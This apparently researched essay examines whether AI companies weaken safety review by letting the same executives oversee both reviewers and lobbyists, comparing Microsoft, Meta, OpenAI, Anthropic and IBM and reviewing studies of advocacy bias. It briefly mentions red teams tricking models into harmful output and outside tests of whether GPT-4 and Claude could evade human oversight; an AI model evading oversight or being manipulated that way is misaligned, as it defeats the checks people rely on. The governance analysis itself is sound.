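| July 2019 to January 2021 | about 200 | 11 |
| January 2021 to May 2023 | about 400 | 14 |
| May 2023 to June 2025 | about 850 | 34 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | about 450 | 38 |

The big increase in these reviews came after May 2023, as generative AI spread through Microsoft's products. Microsoft gave no total for the year in the 2025 report's section on these reviews, but generative AI accounted for 77% of the cases in 2024. Ordinary generative AI releases go through a second review process, which handled more than 1,300 reviews in 2024 and nearly twice as many in the year to June 2026. Microsoft has simplified this process. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software sends them the requirements that apply. This is a sensible way to handle so many releases, but it relies heavily on how a product team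 answers the questions.

Nearly 30% of the sensitive-use cases in the latest year were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. These cases matter for judging the reviewers' independence because a refusal could directly lose the company a sale. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, which covered the 2023 policy paper, noted that Microsoft claims to have turned down some applications. But neither report's section on sensitive uses says how many projects were refused, or how many teams withdrew or substantially changed. Without a count of refusals, readers can't tell how often the reviewers stop a project.

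Those sections also don't record how often a product team contested a requirement, how often executives overruled the reviewers, or whether the public policy team ever objected to a finding. The case studies all end in a release with safeguards. They are useful for learning what reviewers look for, but Microsoft chose them itself, as Google did with its examples.

The reports came out of Microsoft's policy work. The company promised the first one in *Governing AI*, as one of several commitments to the White House. This may help explain why the reports give a much better account of how much work the reviewers do than of what happens when someone disagrees with them, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

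### Who oversees the office

Microsoft claims in its 2026 article that the office "reports into" the board of directors, but the job advertisement places the office inside Corporate, External and Legal Affairs. These can both be true if the office updates the board while executives manage its staff. Microsoft's transparency reports support this reading, as they describe regular updates on responsible AI progress to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which also gives guidance. Microsoft doesn't say in its account of this arrangement that the committee sets Crampton's pay or has to approve a dismissal. Those powers would protect the reviewers more than regular briefings do.

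The committee's name suggests that its members also oversee public policy. If so, a reviewer's concern about lobbying would reach directors who had also heard the lobbyists' side. Those directors might be unusually well placed to notice a conflict, or already committed to the company's position.

Below the board, a Responsible AI Council of senior executives from engineering, sales and other functions meets quarterly. Smith leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Smith is also one of the company's main advocates on AI law, and Scott has a stake in the technology succeeding, so neither is a neutral judge. Two leaders with different interests could still be better than one, because a finding that supported Smith's argument in Washington might be inconvenient for Scott, and vice versa.

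Employees who disagree can report AI problems anonymously, without going through their managers. In the year covered by the 2026 report, Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy and process to deal with concerns about AI. In describing the change, the company didn't say how many AI reports it had received or what it did about them.

### Aether, the red team and Ethics and Society

Microsoft set up Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts, in 2017, before it created the Office of Responsible AI. Aether helped write the AI principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018, and its working groups advise on technical questions such as fairness and reliability. The office's job is to turn principles into rules and make sure teams follow them.

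In 2021 Microsoft described Aether, the office and an engineering group called RAISE as the "hub" of its system, and champions in the engineering and sales teams as the "spokes". RAISE built the tools that engineers needed to follow the rules. This division of labour lets reviewers get technical advice from outside the legal division, where people have less reason to care about legislation. But Aether only gives advice, which an executive can decline.

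The AI Red Team may be a stronger counterweight. It works independently of product teams and carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. When it shows that a model can be tricked into doing something harmful, the result is hard to dispute, even if people still disagree about how much it matters.

Microsoft also had a team called Ethics and Society, which worked with product designers. In March 2023, the press reported that the company had laid off this team during wider job cuts but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which was in its legal division. That choice would fit a company that mainly valued ethics staff for dealing with regulators, but also one that thought the two groups did the same work. Two months later, by its own count, Microsoft still had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, and it planned to add more.

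### A refusal that became a policy position

Microsoft's best-known refusal shows how a review can lead to advocacy. A California police department wanted to use real-time facial recognition through body and patrol-car cameras. Microsoft decided that this was premature and turned down the deal, as Smith later discussed in public. In its 2021 account, the company said the review process had helped it conclude that facial recognition needed new laws. It dated the refusal to 2018, a year before the formal review programme began, so an earlier version of the process must have handled the case.

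Here the people judging the product influenced the people arguing for a law, which is how combining the two roles is supposed to work. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want the law, because a competitor could have taken the police contract it turned down, and a legal limit would have applied to both companies. Both motives led to the same position, so the case can't show which mattered more.

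By 2025, Microsoft routinely linked its internal review to its public policy work. When a new kind of AI appears, the sensitive-uses team writes early guidance for engineers before the company has a formal rule. Microsoft says this guidance later serves as a basis for internal policy and helps its "public policy efforts around new AI models and applications". Reviewers therefore know that the company's advocates may use what they write. This might lead careful reviewers to be more precise, but more anxious ones might avoid stating a risk too plainly before the company has decided what it wants from legislators.

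### Licensing in 2023

*Governing AI* covers both jobs, setting out the laws Microsoft wanted in its first part and describing how the company governed its own AI in its second. Smith signed the foreword and presented the plan in Washington, as GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* reported. Because the paper went out under Smith's name, its proposals are best treated as the company's position, and it is unclear how much of them the office wrote.

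Microsoft argued that governments should license highly capable AI models, preferably through a new agency. It also wanted AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to run only in licensed data centres and to have "safety brakes" that let people shut it down. In its voluntary commitments that July, Microsoft (2023) promised to support a licensing regime for highly capable models.

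Microsoft's internal rules at the time were the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022. The policy paper said these rules required engineering teams to identify possible harms, measure how likely they were and build protections. Sensitive uses got a separate review. Microsoft also promised that experts from outside the product team would try to break high-risk systems before release.

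The public position and the internal rules agree on the basic precautions of testing before release and keeping people in control, but they differ on what should trigger the strictest checks. A licence would have depended on how capable a model was, while a sensitive-use review depended mostly on what a product could do to the people affected by it. That makes the review harder to apply to a powerful model with no particular use yet.

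Microsoft filled some of that gap in February 2025, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework for tracking model capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. The framework was based on commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other organisations made in May 2024 with governments' support. Microsoft had asked governments to license highly capable models 21 months before it published its own framework for handling them. The gap in practice may have been smaller, because Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that it already had a range of policies for such models, and it added internal requirements for generative AI during 2023.

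The licensing plan would have let a public agency refuse permission, while the internal rules gave Microsoft's own executives the final say. In this respect, the company was asking for a tougher check than the one it had. That counts against the simplest worry about combining review and lobbying, which is that the company would tell governments no rules were needed while its reviewers were finding serious problems.

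Microsoft also did not obviously exaggerate the danger of AI to win support for licensing. While arguing for new rules, it cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, which had concluded that GPT-4 and Claude couldn't evade human oversight. A company trying to frighten legislators would probably have given that result less space.

Microsoft still had a commercial interest in the plan. It ran large data centres and had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. Smaller rivals might have struggled to get a licence, even though the paper said that infrastructure operators wouldn't need to be big cloud companies.

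A reader can't infer from the partial match between the public position and the internal standard that the reviewers were independent. If the same office helps to write both, they will tend to agree whichever came first. A public disagreement would be more informative, for example if the reviewers had applied a stricter rule while the company was lobbying against a similar law.

### The EU AI Act and the 2026 rules

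The EU AI Act clearly changed Microsoft's internal rules. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), took effect in February 2025. Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams to find existing products that might violate the bans. It then created new internal restrictions, gave sales staff guidance, and added an explicit ban on social scoring to the code of conduct for its business customers.

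Public policy staff joined lawyers, engineers and governance specialists in groups that decided how Microsoft's standards should change. The company was also involved in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and was urging officials to choose "practical outcomes that are efficient, effective, and interoperable internationally". It had already begun writing its internal model requirements to fit the emerging code.

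A narrower law could therefore shrink the rules that reviewers enforce, as well as remove an argument for their budget. If Microsoft's advocates persuaded the EU to drop a testing requirement, the company would have less reason to include that test in its own rules. The same process can raise standards, as it did with the new restrictions, so its effect depends on what the advocates ask for and whether they get it.

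By 2026 Microsoft sounded warier of regulation than it had three years earlier. Its latest transparency report mentions concern that "overly broad or prescriptive regulation could slow innovation and adoption", and the risk that gaps in the law could undermine trust. But its internal rules had grown. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Crampton announced a redesigned Standard, with core requirements that always apply and extra ones for particular situations, such as AI with advanced hacking abilities. A new policy on emotionally sensitive conversations also requires teams to limit humanlike behaviour in chatbots and protect young users in particular.

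The internal rules didn't shrink as Microsoft became less keen on regulation, which might suggest that lobbying wasn't steadily weakening them. But a longer set of rules isn't necessarily stricter. Microsoft also changed how it sorts products by risk, partly to "right-size" the requirements for each launch, which presumably means some teams have to do less.

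## How do Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM arrange the two jobs?

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have disclosed less about their reporting lines than Microsoft has. Anthropic comes closest, having announced who heads its research and policy teams. The evidence about disputes at Meta includes internal documents made public by reporters and a lawsuit, while at OpenAI it consists of one former manager's signed explanation and a later complaint relayed by anonymous sources.

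### Meta

In 2016, long before Meta had a chatbot, its head of government relations helped decide what could appear on Facebook. The hardest decisions about users' posts went to a small group of executives, which according to Fortune (2016) included Joel Kaplan, who ran government relations from Washington, and Elliot Schrage, the vice president for public policy and communications.

That year Facebook removed a war photograph that people in Norway had posted, and the country's prime minister, Erna Solberg, then posted it herself. Facebook reversed its decision and allowed the photograph, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, apologised to Solberg. A company would understandably want its government relations chief involved when a prime minister is breaking its rules, but the same person would also be involved when a powerful politician complained about a correct decision.

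Kaplan later became deputy to Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who had joined Meta in 2018 to lead its policy and lobbying work. In January 2025 Kaplan was about to replace Clegg as head of the global policy team, according to Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025). Kaplan had argued internally that restrictions on political speech would silence conservatives more than other people. He may have been right, and someone at Meta ought to check whether a rule affects one side more. But because Kaplan had worked in George W. Bush's White House and then managed Meta's relations with Washington, colleagues would have struggled to tell whether his concern was fairness or politics.

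Those arguments were about what people post, but Meta later wrote similar rules for its AI. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. One passage allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

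According to a Reuters story carried by Global News, the document listed its approvers as Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was real, and it removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

Another passage let chatbots write statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race, provided the statements didn't dehumanise them. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* also quoted a note that permitted answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the standards set the limit of what Meta would tolerate. Meta told Engadget that it had clear policies on how its AI characters may respond, and called the passage about children an error. In a published letter, Senator Markey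 called that passage inexplicable and criticised Meta for leaving it in place until Reuters exposed it.

An error is plausible in such a long document, though less so after several departments approved it. The approvals make this the clearest case of policy staff taking part in an AI review at any of the four companies. They don't show who wrote the passage or whether anyone objected.

Lobbying seems an unlikely motive. A rule that lets chatbots flirt with children would be very hard for a lobbyist to defend to a senator, so any public policy staff who read the passage closely had good reason to object. The case is better evidence against one supposed advantage of sharing a team, that people who deal with governments will spot political trouble early. Having an ethicist among the approvers didn't help either.

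A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general suggests that pressure on reviewers can also come from the chief executive. The state alleges that internal emails and messages it obtained show Meta rejecting its integrity staff's recommendations on chatbots at Mark Zuckerberg's urging. Safety staff had warned that AI companions were capable of sexual interactions, and Zuckerberg approved letting minors use them anyway, according to the court filing described in LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. The state chose which messages to file, so they may give a one-sided picture. But if the allegation is right, the reviewers did their job and Zuckerberg overruled them, which could happen under any of the four arrangements.

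Meta is hard to place among those four. In 2016 Kaplan did both jobs himself when a difficult post came up. Public policy staff approved the chatbot standards alongside other departments, and presumably worked in the team that Kaplan now leads. But Meta hasn't made clear who manages the integrity staff, or whether they and the lobbyists report to the same executive below Zuckerberg.

### OpenAI

Until October 2024, OpenAI had a team that did a version of both jobs. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had started on the company's Policy team as a research scientist, become head of policy research, and then advised executives and the board on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). He used "readiness" to mean both the company's preparations and the world's.

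Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the teams started OpenAI's programme for outside experts to attack its models and led the work on its first few system cards, the reports that explain a new model's tests and risks. They also published research on how governments should regulate advanced AI. This is close to the "one team does both" arrangement, although publishing research on regulation is different from lobbying legislators to pass it.

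Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. One was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications were checked from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. He thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but he said "the constraints have become too much" for him.

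Another reason was that Brundage found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He had tried, but was sure he had still been somewhat biased. He also thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. These two concerns closely resemble the accountants' distinction between independence of mind and independence in appearance.

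Brundage's testimony is useful because he signed it and had managed the work. He still recommended OpenAI as an employer, so he doesn't seem to have written out of resentment, though people who leave on good terms may soften what they write. He did not accuse anyone of changing a test result. The checks on publications could have come from lawyers or press officers as easily as from lobbyists.

Brundage thought that policy research, more often than safety and security work, was better done outside a company, though he accepted that OpenAI needed some people inside pushing for good policy positions. On that view, a company would separate the two jobs by moving more of its policy research out and leaving the testers where they are.

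OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its group of economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The rest joined other teams, and Brundage worked on handing some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Fortune (2024) estimated that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. It also reported, citing unnamed sources, that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch.

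Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on publication. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the economics team had left in recent months.

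The message has a named author, but eWeek took it from another publication, which got it from anonymous sources. All of that publication's other claims were also anonymous. Some insiders and outside experts thought that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses, and that it preferred good news, such as a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

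OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told reporters that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had answered the concerns in a message to staff. He did not object to discussing hard subjects, but thought a company that puts AI into the world must also take responsibility for the consequences.

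Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should pair bad news with a plan to deal with it, which would be sensible and might only delay a paper. It could also mean that researchers should consider the company's interests when they decide what to publish, which is roughly what Cunningham was complaining about. Kwon does at least acknowledge that a researcher at OpenAI is in a different position from one at a university.

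OpenAI's public statements don't establish who managed Chatterji, and Kwon's reply doesn't mean he was in charge of the team. If Chatterji answered to the head of global affairs, the economists and lobbyists shared an executive, and the complaint about an "advocacy arm" would be partly accurate as a description of the reporting structure. If he answered to the head of research or directly to the chief executive, any pressure came by another route.

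The headings on OpenAI's website suggest some separation between the two jobs. OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda in June under "Global Affairs", with sections on the safety of its most advanced models and on how workers will cope with AI. The economists' work appears under "Research". OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes data they released in October on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. The headings are little evidence of who reports to whom. The data release matters more because outside economists can now look for unwelcome patterns themselves, although OpenAI still chooses what to release, and data on chatbot use can't show directly who lost a job.

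Brundage and Cunningham both objected to limits on publication, and neither has publicly said that a lobbyist interfered with a safety test. This fits the expectation, raised earlier about Google's chatbot studies, that pressure will appear first in research where the main result is a paper. Researchers are also most likely to talk about this kind of pressure, because they know what they wanted to publish.

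OpenAI's current arrangement is especially unclear because so many people in it have left. By mid-August 2026 it had lost Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; and Achiam, who had become chief futurist. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed them among a much larger group that included the chief revenue officer. One unnamed source told Axios that people saw the exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, a claim that suits the company.

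Bakalar had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and the company had no replacement, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI responded that several teams developing its models already do ethics work. This would keep the work far from lobbyists, but it increases the self-review threat. In November OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president, as chief corporate affairs officer. The job covers global communications and the company's public positioning, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says Uber's Jill Hazelbaker Will Lead Corporate Affairs*. The announcement gave no sign that safety testers or economists would report to her.

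### Anthropic

Of the four companies, Anthropic separates research from policy most clearly. In March 2026 it put three research teams into a new body, the Anthropic Institute, under Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI systems can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy.

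Public Policy, led by Sarah Heck, stayed outside the Institute. Anthropic described Public Policy's job as working on subjects where the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives", such as transparency about models and export controls. The Institute's job was to report candidly on what the company was learning. It is reasonable to divide the work by whether the company has already taken a position.

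In practice, the two jobs are less clearly separated. The Institute is meant to work with people outside the company, including workers whose jobs AI may replace, and what it learns is supposed to influence how Anthropic acts. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes turning technical findings into evidence for decision-makers, under a heading about "bridging research and policy". A tester who explains a finding about some danger to a national security official isn't necessarily lobbying, but if the company wants a law on that danger, the explanation supports its case whether or not the tester intends it to.

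Anthropic's public position is unusual in that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the White House, accused the company of using fear to win rules that would suit it, as eWeek noted in its account of the OpenAI dispute. Whether or not Sacks was right, a finding by an Anthropic economist that AI was destroying few jobs would be awkward for the company. At OpenAI, by Cunningham's account, the opposite finding was awkward. Economists at the two companies could therefore feel pressure to draw different conclusions from the same data.

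The Institute has hired people who could resist that. Anton Korinek, who leads a project on how AI could change the economy, is on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia, so he has another job to return to. Zoë Hitzig previously studied AI's economic and social effects at OpenAI. Anthropic wanted Hitzig to connect its economic research to the way it trains models, which would let the company use the findings as well as publish them.

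In August 2026 Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. He is in charge of policy and government relationships worldwide, so Heck's team presumably answers to him. Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Anthropic's announcement of the Institute didn't name Clark's manager. The two jobs are in separate teams under one executive if Clark also reports to Daniela Amodei, but in separate divisions if he reports to Dario Amodei.

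Cuéllar came from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small independent body that is supposed to hold Anthropic to its public mission. He had joined it in January and stepped down to take the job. His time there probably helps him understand the company's safety commitments better than most heads of lobbying would. He also went straight from overseeing the company to speaking for it. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, but future trustees now know they could get such a job. A waiting period between the two roles would easily fix this.

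The move matters because the Trust has power over safety decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses dangerous models and when it may go ahead with them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain its reasoning. When that reasoning depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to those that already exist, both the board and the Trust must approve the report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An independent third party must also review the report if the model meets the very high bar for "highly capable" and the company has removed a significant amount from the published version.

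The requirement for approval is well aimed, because "our rivals' models are already this dangerous" is a natural argument for releasing a product and a convenient one for a lobbyist who wants to avoid rules that apply to one company alone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust further powers in version 3.2. The Trust can now ask for an outside review of any risk report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and gets regular briefings. The right to approve reviewers is much stronger than the briefings that Microsoft's board committee receives, because it stops managers from picking a friendly firm on their own.

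The board is less separate from the lobbying. Daniela Amodei chairs it and also manages the head of global affairs. Dario Amodei is a director too. So when a marginal-risk report comes up for approval, the chair may have heard that week what Cuéllar has been telling the White House.

The Trust is the main protection against this. Under the structure Anthropic set out for its stock market listing, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The executives therefore can't choose most of the board unless the Trust agrees, so it matters who the trustees are and where they go after they leave the Trust.

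Anthropic's most visible recent dispute was about its advocacy. In October 2026, critics attacked a leaked draft of an AI bill that the company had written. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, on which it was based. He thought it might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The dispute shows that a company can separate research from policy fairly carefully and still lobby for things that safety advocates dislike. Mowshowitz's opinion of the bill doesn't bear on whether anyone influenced a test.

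Joe Benton, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in late August and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blamed competition, arguing that every leading company spends too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton stressed that this was "not about one particular company". Like Brundage's, this is signed testimony from someone who knew the work. If Benton is right, even a perfect reporting line would not remove the biggest pressure on reviewers.

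### IBM

In May 2023 Christina Montgomery testified about rules for AI before a US Senate subcommittee, introducing herself as IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and co-chair of its AI Ethics Board (Montgomery, 2023, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*). She was speaking for the company on regulation while helping to lead its internal ethics body. This is the most direct form of the advocacy threat, even though testimony, unlike lobbying behind closed doors, is public and let senators question someone who knew how the reviews worked.

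IBM's board has members from several disciplines, and part of its job is to help ensure that uses of AI fit the company's principles. IBM (2024) still named Montgomery as co-chair in November 2024, when it marked the board's fifth anniversary. A co-chair shares control, which offers some protection, but how much depends largely on who the other co-chair is and whether the two ever disagree.

Montgomery also ran IBM's lobbying for a time. According to NACD's *Christina Montgomery* profile, she created the ethics board and was acting vice president of global government and regulatory affairs shortly before she left IBM. The Org's *Christina Montgomery* page describes a global team under her that worked on issues such as digital trade and technology regulation. She moved to General Motors in May 2025 after 30 years as a lawyer at IBM, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance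 Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025).

The profiles don't give dates for the lobbying job. The Org lists the ethics board among her earlier positions, which suggests that she gave it up first, but online career profiles are often imprecise about this. If she held both posts at once, IBM combined the two jobs more closely than any other company here, with one person leading both the ethics board and government relations. Otherwise, her career looks more like Verity Harding's at Google and DeepMind, but in the opposite order.

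IBM's arrangement depended on one person, who has since left. IBM may have given both jobs to a single successor or split them between different people. There is no well-known case of IBM's board changing or dropping a finding for political reasons. This may be because the board works well, or because IBM sells its AI mostly to other businesses, where it attracts far less attention than a chatbot with a billion users.

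### The six companies compared

The table includes Google and Microsoft for comparison. "Unknown" means the company has not made the reporting line clear in public, so the two jobs may still be combined. Microsoft and Anthropic are easier to criticise than the others partly because they have published more.

| Company | Review or research | Advocacy | Shared executive below the chief executive | Degree of sharing |
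|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Responsibility team from DeepMind | Global affairs | Head of global affairs, presumably | Separate teams, one executive, since September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | The office's policy team, with Government Affairs | Natasha Crampton | Separate teams, one executive |
| Meta | Legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the chatbot rules | Global policy team, under Joel Kaplan | Unknown | Unknown, but policy staff took part in approval |
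| OpenAI | Several teams; their leaders' managers are unknown | Global Affairs | Unknown | Unknown; before October 2024, one team did testing and policy research |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Institute, under Jack Clark, whose manager is unknown | Global affairs, under Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who reports to Daniela Amodei | Unknown | Separate teams; whether they share an executive is unknown |
| IBM | AI Ethics Board; current co-chairs unknown | Government and regulatory affairs; current head unknown | Unknown | Unknown; Christina Montgomery held both roles, perhaps at different times |

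## Does arguing for a position change a person's judgement?

Natasha Crampton runs Microsoft's AI reviews and also meets policymakers, and Christina Montgomery was helping to lead IBM's ethics board when she testified about AI rules. Combining these roles matters because arguing for one side probably changes what people believe. Researchers have found this effect in debaters, law students and practising lawyers, and a similar bias in forensic experts hired by one side. The effect is often small, though, and some attempts to produce it have failed.

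The effect is hard to study because people usually choose what they argue for. A lobbyist who thinks testing laws are unnecessary may have thought so before taking the job. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that records from real court cases show expert witnesses favouring the side that hired them, but the reason can't be determined from those records. A lawyer may have hired an expert who already agreed. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. If the two groups then disagree, the assignment is the likely cause.

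### Debaters

Competitive debating suits this kind of study because organisers already assign sides by chance. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Each debater had 15 minutes to prepare a case for or against a motion, such as one to break up certain technology companies.

Just before each debate, the debaters estimated how likely it was that certain facts related to the motion were true. They also estimated how likely the side in favour was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. They could win money for accurate answers. They then divided a donation between a neutral charity and one whose work was linked to the motion.

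At the start of the tournament, the two groups held the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were about 7 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. They were also about 6 points apart on who would win in the other rooms, which had nothing to do with their own skill. Their donations did not clearly differ until after the debate. An hour of listening to the other side didn't reliably narrow any of these gaps, and at the two competitions where the researchers checked, most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

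The effects on beliefs and confidence were modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies.

Even the 7-point gap probably overstates the effect in a company. It is the difference between people arguing opposite sides, but a company's advocates all argue the same side, so it is better to compare an advocate with somebody neutral. The judges at two of the competitions answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between those of the two sides, which suggests that each side shifted by 3 or 4 points. The judges were also slightly more accurate, with a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters.

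The more experienced half of the debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as the rest, but their confidence was just as biased. This is mildly encouraging for senior reviewers, although years of reviewing should develop different skills from years of debating.

### Law students and lawyers

A lawyer has to argue a client's case and also tell the client honestly whether it will win. A company asks for something similar from someone who reviews its AI and speaks for it in public. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) tested whether law students could argue a case and still judge it honestly. As a classroom exercise, 391 students at two leading American law schools held a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. Spamann randomly assigned them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play a judge. Afterwards,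 they anonymously predicted which side would win.

Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those who had played judges and a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Most students had known their role for less than an hour. One class had known for five days and showed about the same gap, though Spamann didn't assign the extra time at random.

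A 30-point gap is equally consistent with all the students changing their minds a bit and, as Spamann noted, with 70% of them being unaffected. Some reviewers may therefore be able to do both jobs well, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance.

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people, including two groups of 200 practising lawyers. The researchers asked the lawyers to imagine either that a chemical company had hired them to sue a former employee, Harrison West, for revealing trade secrets, or that West had hired them to defend him. The lawyers then read about good and bad things West had done, such as returning extra change to a cashier or stealing a bike, and judged whether each act reflected his true self.

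In the first group, West's lawyers thought that 69% of the good acts and 47% of the bad ones reflected who he really was. The company's lawyers thought that 49% of the good acts and 64% of the bad ones did. None of them had argued anything yet; they had only written a few sentences about what they would find fulfilling in the job. If this carries over to AI companies, a reviewer who expects to defend a model before a committee may already be judging it differently.

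In another of the experiments, the bias affected what people did as well as what they thought. Participants all saw the same record of a quiz player who had sometimes cheated, and could add or deduct up to five cents for each honest or dishonest answer. Those about to campaign for the player added 4.1 cents for honesty and deducted 3.0 for cheating, while those about to campaign against the player added 3.6 and deducted 4.2.

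The researchers dropped about 16% of respondents for failing attention checks, according to Melnikoff's *Reporting Summary* (2020), but they had planned these exclusions in advance, so this isn't a serious worry. A bigger limit is that nobody can look up a person's true self, so respondents had much more freedom to see what they wanted to see than a reviewer counting how many hostile prompts got past a filter.

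### Experts hired by one side

Most AI reviewers don't argue the company's case themselves. The testers whom Google moved into global affairs, for example, work for people who do. Their position is closer to that of a forensic expert, who must assess the evidence objectively but is paid by the prosecution or the defence.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same files on sexual offenders. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. They recruited experienced practitioners by offering a two-day workshop in return for paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The participants therefore did this kind of work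 for a living and thought the case was real.

Experts who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed the defense had, even though both groups read identical files. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means about 80% of prosecution-side experts would score an offender above the defense-side average.

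The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reported that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools, which asks an expert to rate psychopathic traits. The other tool uses a more standardised method to estimate the risk of reoffending. This difference may be the most useful result for AI review, because it suggests that a company can reduce the bias by changing how reviewers measure risk, even without reorganising its teams.

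A more recent experiment produced a weaker result. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a case in which a child alleged sexual abuse. They told each participant that they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the alleged victim's side did.

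If AI reviewers behaved like this, two of them might give a model the same risk rating while one report focused on the failed attacks and the other on the few that worked. The ratings would look unbiased, but legislators would get different impressions of the model depending on which report they read. The study may also have missed a real difference in the ratings, because it had fewer participants than planned, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology.

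### Failed and weaker replications

Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier attempts to create the same bias with letters from the defence or the prosecution. Sauerland and colleagues succeeded, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not. A letter may be too weak to make someone feel they belong to a side.

In a 1995 experiment, Babcock and colleagues had students negotiate a settlement in a fictitious legal dispute. Students who knew their side before they read the case file disagreed more about a fair settlement, and about what a judge would award, than students who learned their side afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues report that another team repeated the experiment in 2019 and found effects about half as large on average. They knew of no exact replication of any other study in their review.

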